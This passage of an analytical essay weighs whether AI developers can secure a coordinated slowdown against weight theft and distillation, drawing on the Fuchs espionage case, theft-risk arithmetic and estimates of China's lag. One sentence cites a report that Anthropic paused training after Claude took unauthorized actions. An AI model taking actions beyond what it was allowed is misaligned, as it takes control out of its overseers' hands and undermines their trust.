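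Fuchs told the Soviet Union what he knew about uranium separation. Then, in June 1945, he gave it a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, more than a month before the bomb's first test. In September he added figures on how much bomb material the American factories were producing. After returning to Britain in 1946 he kept passing information to the Soviet Union, including early ideas for a hydrogen bomb. He confessed in January 1950.

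The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed the American plutonium design. A US congressional committee concluded in 1951 that atomic espionage had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), put the saving at one to two years. These estimates cover several spies, and nobody can confidently isolate Fuchs's share. Theodore Hall, a young American whom Los Alamos had recruited from Harvard, independently gave the Soviets information about the same bomb. The Soviets would therefore probably have learned its basic principle without Fuchs, though in less detail and with less reason to trust it.

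The design did not give the Soviet Union uranium or factories, and Holloway argues that the supply of uranium strongly affected the pace of its bomb project. An AI developer with stolen methods and too few chips would be in a similar position. But a theft that saved an outsider the same one to two years today would more than erase the usual American lead in AI, which Amodei puts at six to twelve months.

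Groves tried to limit such losses with compartments, a rule that people should know only what their jobs required. The rule had some effect. The Americans kept the British Mission out of Hanford, the Washington State site where reactors made plutonium, so Fuchs could reveal little about how those reactors worked.

Compartmentalization was much less effective inside Los Alamos. Its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, had persuaded Groves to let scientists discuss problems across groups because he thought this would speed up the work. Fuchs worked on a central problem and talked freely with the people working on the others. He could therefore describe the whole bomb, which an engineer confined to one component could not have done.

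Alan Nunn May, another British physicist with communist sympathies, had also passed British vetting. He worked at the allied laboratory in Montreal, which cooperated with the Americans but stayed separate from Los Alamos. In 1945 he gave Soviet intelligence a report and tiny samples of uranium, but he did not have the design of a bomb to give. The two men had different specialities, so the comparison is not exact, but working at a separate laboratory limited how much May could learn.

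Discovering a spy can also end the partnership. When Fuchs confessed, Britain and the United States were negotiating a return to close nuclear cooperation, which Congress had largely cut off in 1946. The talks collapsed, and full cooperation did not resume until 1958. Members of an AI coalition would find it harder to go back to working separately if they had already closed their own projects.

### Closing a weak project without letting its weakness in

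Whether merging removes C as the weakest link depends on why C is weak. If its staff are trustworthy but its buildings and computers are poorly secured, moving the weights to A and deleting every copy at C solves most of the problem. If C has vetted its staff badly, moving them to A lets them reach A's secrets too. Fuchs posed this kind of danger, and better locks at Los Alamos would not have stopped him from reporting what he had learned through his own work.

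A will seldom know in advance which problem it is taking on, so it should take in C's assets before C's people. In the first weeks, C can lend its chips and destroy its weights under outside supervision, while its staff work on weaker models. A can then admit the few people it needs, after vetting them itself, and give them access only to the work they are there to do. C's managers would in effect be closing their company relying on a promise, so A would have to offer them something binding, such as a share of its profits.

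Vetting C's staff might take so long that they couldn't help until a six-month slowdown was over. In recent years, a US top-secret clearance has often taken more than six months. Developers that think they may need to merge could begin vetting one another's key staff to a common standard while their projects are still separate. This would improve their security even if they never merged.

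## Is a coordinated slowdown easier or harder to secure than a unilateral one?

Three developers that slow down together without merging have three models to guard instead of one, and a theft from any of them can spoil the slowdown for all. By that count, a coordinated slowdown is harder to secure than a unilateral one, but thieves can steal the rivals' models whether or not their owners join. If one developer slows down alone, a poorly defended rival still has a model that can be stolen, and that model may soon be as good as the one the first developer is holding back.

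A fair comparison therefore counts only what an agreement changes. Suppose that when A stops, B and C are six months behind it, the outsider is twelve months behind it, and everyone who hasn't stopped advances at the same pace. If B and C never stop, they stay six months ahead of the outsider, so stealing from either would always gain it six months of progress. If they agree to stop once they reach A's level, the outsider catches up a year after A stops and then has nothing to gain by stealing from them.

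A coordinated slowdown also makes a theft more damaging to A's plans. When A slows down alone, B and C will overtake it after six months even if nothing is stolen. A coalition hopes to slow down for longer, so it has more to lose. A stolen model also stays as good as anything the members have while they are under a ceiling, instead of soon falling behind the newest models as it would in a race.

### How much time each one buys

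The time a slowdown gains is how long A can stay at its present level before a developer that hasn't agreed to stop there catches up. If A acts alone, B and C catch up after six months, so A gains at most six months. If B and C also agree to stop at that level, A gains at most twelve months, because the outsider catches up then.

A theft can end the coalition's slowdown early. The three developers in the running example face a 36.8% chance of at least one theft a year. Assume the worst about the consequences, so that any theft brings the outsider up to the ceiling at once and the benefit ends that day. If thefts are equally likely at any time, the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−λt), where λ = −ln(1 − yearly risk). Adding up that chance over the whole year gives the average time bought:

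(1 − e^(−λ))/λ years

With a yearly risk of 36.8%, λ is 0.459 and the average is 0.80 years, or 9.6 months, well above the six months A could get alone. The coalition has a 63% chance of getting the full twelve months, but about a 20% chance of getting less than six. The yearly risk would have to reach about 80% before the average fell to six months.

These results depend on the gaps between the developers and on how quickly a thief can use what it stole. Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the risk at 36.8%.

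| Assumption | A alone, at most | Coalition, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals 6 months behind, outsider 12 | 6 months | 9.6 months |
| Rivals 11 months behind | 11 months | 9.6 months |
| Rivals 2 months behind | 2 months | 9.6 months |
| Outsider 4 months behind | 4 months | 3.7 months |
| Thief needs 3 months to use a stolen model | 6 months | 10.6 months |
| Thief needs 6 months | 6 months | 11.4 months |

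A hardly needs its rivals' cooperation if they are far behind, but it can slow down very little without it if they are close. An outsider only four months behind A is ahead of B and C, so promises from B and C would help A very little. A would do better to seek an agreement with the outsider.

If the thief needs d years before it can use a stolen model, the average becomes d + (1 − e^(−λ(1 − d)))/λ. With a delay of six months, even a theft on the first day leaves the coalition with as much time as A could have had alone. An outsider short of chips or skilled staff might well need six months to train a better model from what it stole, but it could use the stolen model for cyberattacks much sooner.

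The 9.6-month figure is calculated as if B and C were at the ceiling from the first day, but they start six months below it. An outsider that steals B's model on the first day gains six months and reaches the ceiling at the end of the sixth month, which is when A's slowdown would have ended if A had acted alone. Correcting for this raises the coalition's average to 10.2 months. So A gets at least as much time from an agreement as from acting alone, provided the agreement neither makes theft more likely nor helps B and C catch up faster.

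Those two conditions determine the outcome when the rivals are 11 months behind. If B and C catch up at their own pace, the coalition averages 11.4 months, while A alone averages 10.7 after accounting for its own 5% risk of theft. The agreement therefore gains less than three weeks, which would hardly justify negotiating it. If A's partners learn so much from A that they reach the ceiling immediately, the average falls to 9.6 months, which is less than A would average alone.

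The same thing happens against the determined state from the earlier example, which had a 98.4% chance each year of stealing from at least one of the three. A alone would average 4.8 months, since the state might steal A's model too. A coalition whose members all started at the ceiling would average only 2.9 months. If B and C had to reach the ceiling by themselves, the coalition would average 5.1 months, slightly better than A alone. Against an attacker that strong, what the members tell one another matters more than the number of members.

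### How far behind is the outsider?

China is the outsider that most advocates of a slowdown worry about, and estimates of how far it lags behind the United States differ less than the debate suggests. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports that Epoch AI found an average lag of about seven months. Epoch dates models by their public release, but American companies often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. The article therefore adds about two months to the American lead. Brookings, a think tank, puts the lag at several months or more.

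Anthropic's own people give similar estimates. Tarun Chhabra, interviewed in Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, put the lead at six to nine months, within Amodei's range of six to twelve. He thought it would be closer to 18 months if Chinese developers were not distilling American models. Anthropic has a commercial and political interest in measures against distillation, but others also think distillation has a large effect.

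The think tank IFP used computing power to estimate the American lead over China, according to ChinaTalk. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. On past trends, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation cuts this lead by about half, to 6.5 months. The evidence for the size of that cut is thin, coming largely from a few experiments such as those DeepSeek published with its R1 model, but the result agrees with the lag that Epoch observed.

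Followers gain from more than distillation. A ChinaTalk article prefers the term "drafting", after cyclists who ride close behind the leader to save energy. A company several months behind can also copy methods that others have proved to work, and can buy training data and practice tasks more cheaply once they are no longer new. The article estimates that without any drafting, China would be 13 to 14 months behind.

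Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are another measure of what outsiders already have. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best of them trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. That estimate is more than a year old, and the average includes American models such as Meta's Llama as well as Chinese ones. Since outsiders can already use the best open-weight model, stealing the coalition's best model would gain them at most the difference between the two.

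For a lag of T years instead of one, the formula becomes (1 − e^(−λT))/λ. Putting these estimates into it shows how much theft matters at each lag.

| Outsider's lag | Average time bought at a 36.8% yearly risk | With no thefts at all |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.8 months | 3 months |
| 7 months | 6.1 months | 7 months |
| 9 months | 7.6 months | 9 months |
| 13 months | 10.2 months | 13 months |
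| 18 months | 13.0 months | 18 months |

Perfect security would add less than a month to the average at a lag of seven months, and five months at a lag of 18. A coalition with a small lead has little for thieves to take and little time to build secure rooms or replace chips. Better security helps most when the members have a long lead and expect to keep it.

The gap between the American companies is smaller. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Amodei thinks they are often only a few months apart. If the leader is three months ahead of its American rivals and nine ahead of China, it can gain at most three months by slowing down alone, and an average of 7.6 months in a coalition with the risk assumed here. In most current proposals, American companies coordinate while China remains free to continue.

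### What an agreement could make harder

The clearest disadvantage of a coordinated slowdown is that several equally good models remain in several places for longer. This conclusion rests on reasoning from Kunreuther and Heal's economic models and on arithmetic, because there has been no coalition whose losses anyone could count. In the example, the chance of at least one theft is 20.5% over six months and 36.8% over twelve. If A slows down alone for six months, the chance that it loses its own model is only 2.5%. Part of the coalition's higher risk would exist without an agreement, because C could lose its model whether or not it signed. But the agreement adds six months of restraint, during which the models must be protected and an attacker has more time to recruit an employee or wait for a mistake.

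Information that passes between members, or through evaluators who work for several of them, can increase exposure even if no one copies any weights. The pressure to share could be strong. Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors propose a verified slowdown across several countries, and Kokotajlo said that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights" so that outside groups can check them, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). That would make cheating harder, but it would also give outsiders the training methods, which can take them past the ceiling if they have enough chips.

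Kokotajlo's proposal is consistent if China is a member and every large project is inspected, because then a published method wouldn't help anyone race. It would be a poor rule for an American coalition without China. Letting inspectors repeat parts of a training run on trusted computers, as Shavit proposed, would reveal less than publication. But those computers would hold records from competing developers, so they would need to be at least as secure as the best-protected developer's own. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls such shared infrastructure "a tall order".

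Developers already guard against transferring methods by accident. For example, Anthropic made redactions in METR's assessment, and OpenAI set limits on its evaluators. Such caution makes an accidental transfer less likely, but it leaves members of a coordinated slowdown knowing less about one another.

Members of a coalition also have to rely on one another to be careful. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both make this point in their safety policies, and American defence contractors have filed false reports on their own security, which is evidence that the worry is reasonable. thezvi doubts that anyone could write a rule for risk reports that xAI or Meta would find hard to game if they wanted to. A developer acting alone depends on its rivals too, since C's model is just as easy to steal, but it doesn't plan on C being secure. A coalition might hold its ceiling for a year, believing that no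 outsider has caught up, even though an undetected theft ended the benefit in the second month.

The ceiling may be hard to define. On a ChinaTalk podcast in September, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued that nobody can measure the frontier. If he is right, members could disagree in good faith about whether one of them had exceeded the ceiling, a dispute that a company slowing down alone does not face.

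### What an agreement could make easier

Slowing down frees people to work on security, though all the evidence for this comes from companies acting alone. When Anthropic moved product engineers to security work in 2026, its product teams stopped developing new features, and some researchers who trained its models moved to safeguards work. Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

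One stated purpose of the delay Anthropic announced in November was to protect model weights. Mathur reports that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees, including senior technical leaders, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It also planned to move more of its research into restricted computing clusters to protect its methods. It planned to replace outside software with its own, which would reduce its dependence on suppliers like those whose failures exposed Mercor.

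These are Anthropic's own accounts. They show that a company can begin this work without waiting for its rivals, but not how much harder its weights are to steal. An agreement could give companies more time for the work, because every member could take the same months without losing ground to the others. Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay for a company whose American competitors are often only a few months behind. Anthropic may extend the delay if it is unhappy with its progress in January, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, but each extension uses up more of its lead.

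The same reasoning applies to protections that slow research. Rivals that accept the same rules lose the same working time, so none has to fear that its own caution will put it last. Companies do accept some inconvenience without an agreement. For example, Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic has blocked most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. But AI Lab Watch's argument that no company will adopt SL5 alone concerns much larger burdens.

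IFP's estimate can be used to work out roughly how much protections that use up computing power would delay a developer. A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, so if it is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth about three and a quarter months. A security system that used up a fifth of a developer's computing power would set it back about one month. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* assumes a smaller, tenfold American advantage and estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would reduce it by perhaps 1 or 2%. By the same conversion, a 2% reduction is worth about three days.

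A country nine months ahead can lose one month and keep most of its lead, but a company three months ahead of its nearest rival would lose a third of its lead. This is the best argument for developers to jointly adopt protections that slow their work. Converting lost computing power into months of delay leaves out the time that staff lose to secure rooms, approvals and separate networks, which could easily matter more than the computing power. It also assumes that past trends in computing and capability continue.

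Shared warnings are another possible advantage of coordination, though developers already share some without a slowdown. Irregular alerted its other customers after Anthropic found the fault in Irregular's tests, and members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange information about threats. An agreement might make companies more willing to report an attack quickly, because a theft from one member would leave all the others with less time, but nobody has tested this. A company might also hide a theft more carefully if reporting it could lead to expulsion.

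Governments might be more willing to help a coalition with security than to help one company, because it is easier to justify spending public money on designs that every frontier company could use. IFP recommends that the US government lead the development of guidelines for protecting model weights and test them in a government facility. Scher and Thiergart suggest that strong export controls and very strong protection of weights might make an international agreement unnecessary, at least in the short term, because the United States could then limit its own developers without fear that others would reach the frontier first.

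They argue that slowing down without China requires good security. The American companies would still have to slow down together, but a law could require this, so they would not need to trust one another's promises. However, this approach depends on closing every large leak, not only preventing theft.

Finally, members would have less reason to steal from one another. If B may not build anything better than A's model, B gains little from A's weights once it has reached the ceiling. This argument is untested, and it is weaker for methods. B could store A's methods and use them when the ceiling lifted, and it would have more to store if the coalition allowed research to continue. Less theft between members would also be only a small benefit if the outsider kept trying as hard to steal as before.

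### Leaks that better security does not stop

A coalition that guards its weights perfectly could still lose its lead through customers who distil its models. MiniMax alone accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February complaint, and it focused on having the model write software on its own. ChinaTalk adds that an Alibaba campaign, revealed in September, involved 151 million exchanges and targeted software engineering and long tasks. These skills matter to a slowdown because AI research consists largely of writing and testing software.

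Developers have become better at preventing distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect attempts to extract it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers collect 90 to 99% less data. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. But Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around these measures. Resellers in China provide access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. A model that writes software also has to show the code and many of the actions it takes, so a distiller can learn from those without seeing the reasoning.

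A developer acting alone has only a weak defence against distillation. If A withholds its best model, distillers can use B's as soon as it is about as good. If all three members withhold theirs, outsiders have no equally good model to query. A ChinaTalk article argues that this could preserve the American lead during a slowdown. If following American companies closely is worth about six months to Chinese developers, and the American companies hold their models back for an extra six months, the Chinese developers lose about six months of new models to learn from.

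Withholding models could gain the coalition more time than stopping theft would. With an outsider seven months behind and a yearly theft risk of 36.8%, the coalition gains an average of 6.1 months. Eliminating theft raises that to 7. If withholding models ended drafting completely and gave the outsider a lag of 13 months, the average would rise to 10.2 with the theft risk unchanged. That is an upper estimate, because Chinese developers would keep what they had already learned and could still read published research and buy the same training data. Withheld models also bring in no revenue and become more attractive to thieves.

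If a member at the ceiling openly released its weights, the whole coalition would lose the benefit that day. In the original example, with the outsider twelve months behind, a 20% chance of this each year would cut the average time bought from 9.6 to 8.7 months, and even perfect protection against theft would raise it only to 10.8. An agreement can forbid members from publishing their weights, while a developer acting alone cannot impose that rule on its rivals. The rule would be hard to enforce, though, because a member that has decided to leave can publish first, and no later penalty would recover the weights.

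An outsider can also publish what it obtains. Several leading Chinese developers usually release their weights, so a capability that one of them obtained through distillation could soon reach every other outsider, including the criminal gangs and hostile groups that the coalition's defences had kept out.

### If no slowdown can be fully secured

Some people doubt that a coordinated slowdown can be secured. They argue that a determined state will eventually breach the developers' security, which the developers themselves don't deny. Distillers adapt, researchers change jobs, and ideas spread through papers and conversations at parties. If nobody can measure the frontier, the members can't tell when they have lost their lead. The blogger Alberto concluded in September that a coordinated slowdown probably wouldn't happen, because President Trump had rejected it and China's *Global Times* had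 called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. If a coalition formed anyway, its members would be giving up money and progress for a lead that others could take from them.

This is a strong argument against relying on a slowdown to keep a capability out of other hands for good, but a weaker one against a slowdown that only needs to last long enough for particular work. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too simple for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He believes researchers can learn a great deal from current models, so "even an extra year or two" spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wanted the United States to stay ahead of China, made a similar point in 2024 in "The Free World Must Prevail", a section of *Situational Awareness*: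 "Every month of lead will matter for safety too."

On this view, an imperfectly secured slowdown still has value if developers use the time to put safeguards in place. Three months spent finishing a monitoring system may be worth more than a year spent mostly waiting. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune that the summer's pauses were a good first step, but that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing and companies needed to use the extra time to add them.

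But if China is six to twelve months behind and keeps its pace, an American coalition gains at most six to twelve months, which is shorter than Amodei's year or two, even if nobody steals anything. It could gain more if withholding its models slowed Chinese developers down, as ChinaTalk predicts, or if the American lead is larger than Amodei believes, as thezvi thinks. Otherwise, a two-year slowdown needs China to take part. IFP recommends that Washington use its existing talks with Beijing to prepare ways of verifying an agreement.
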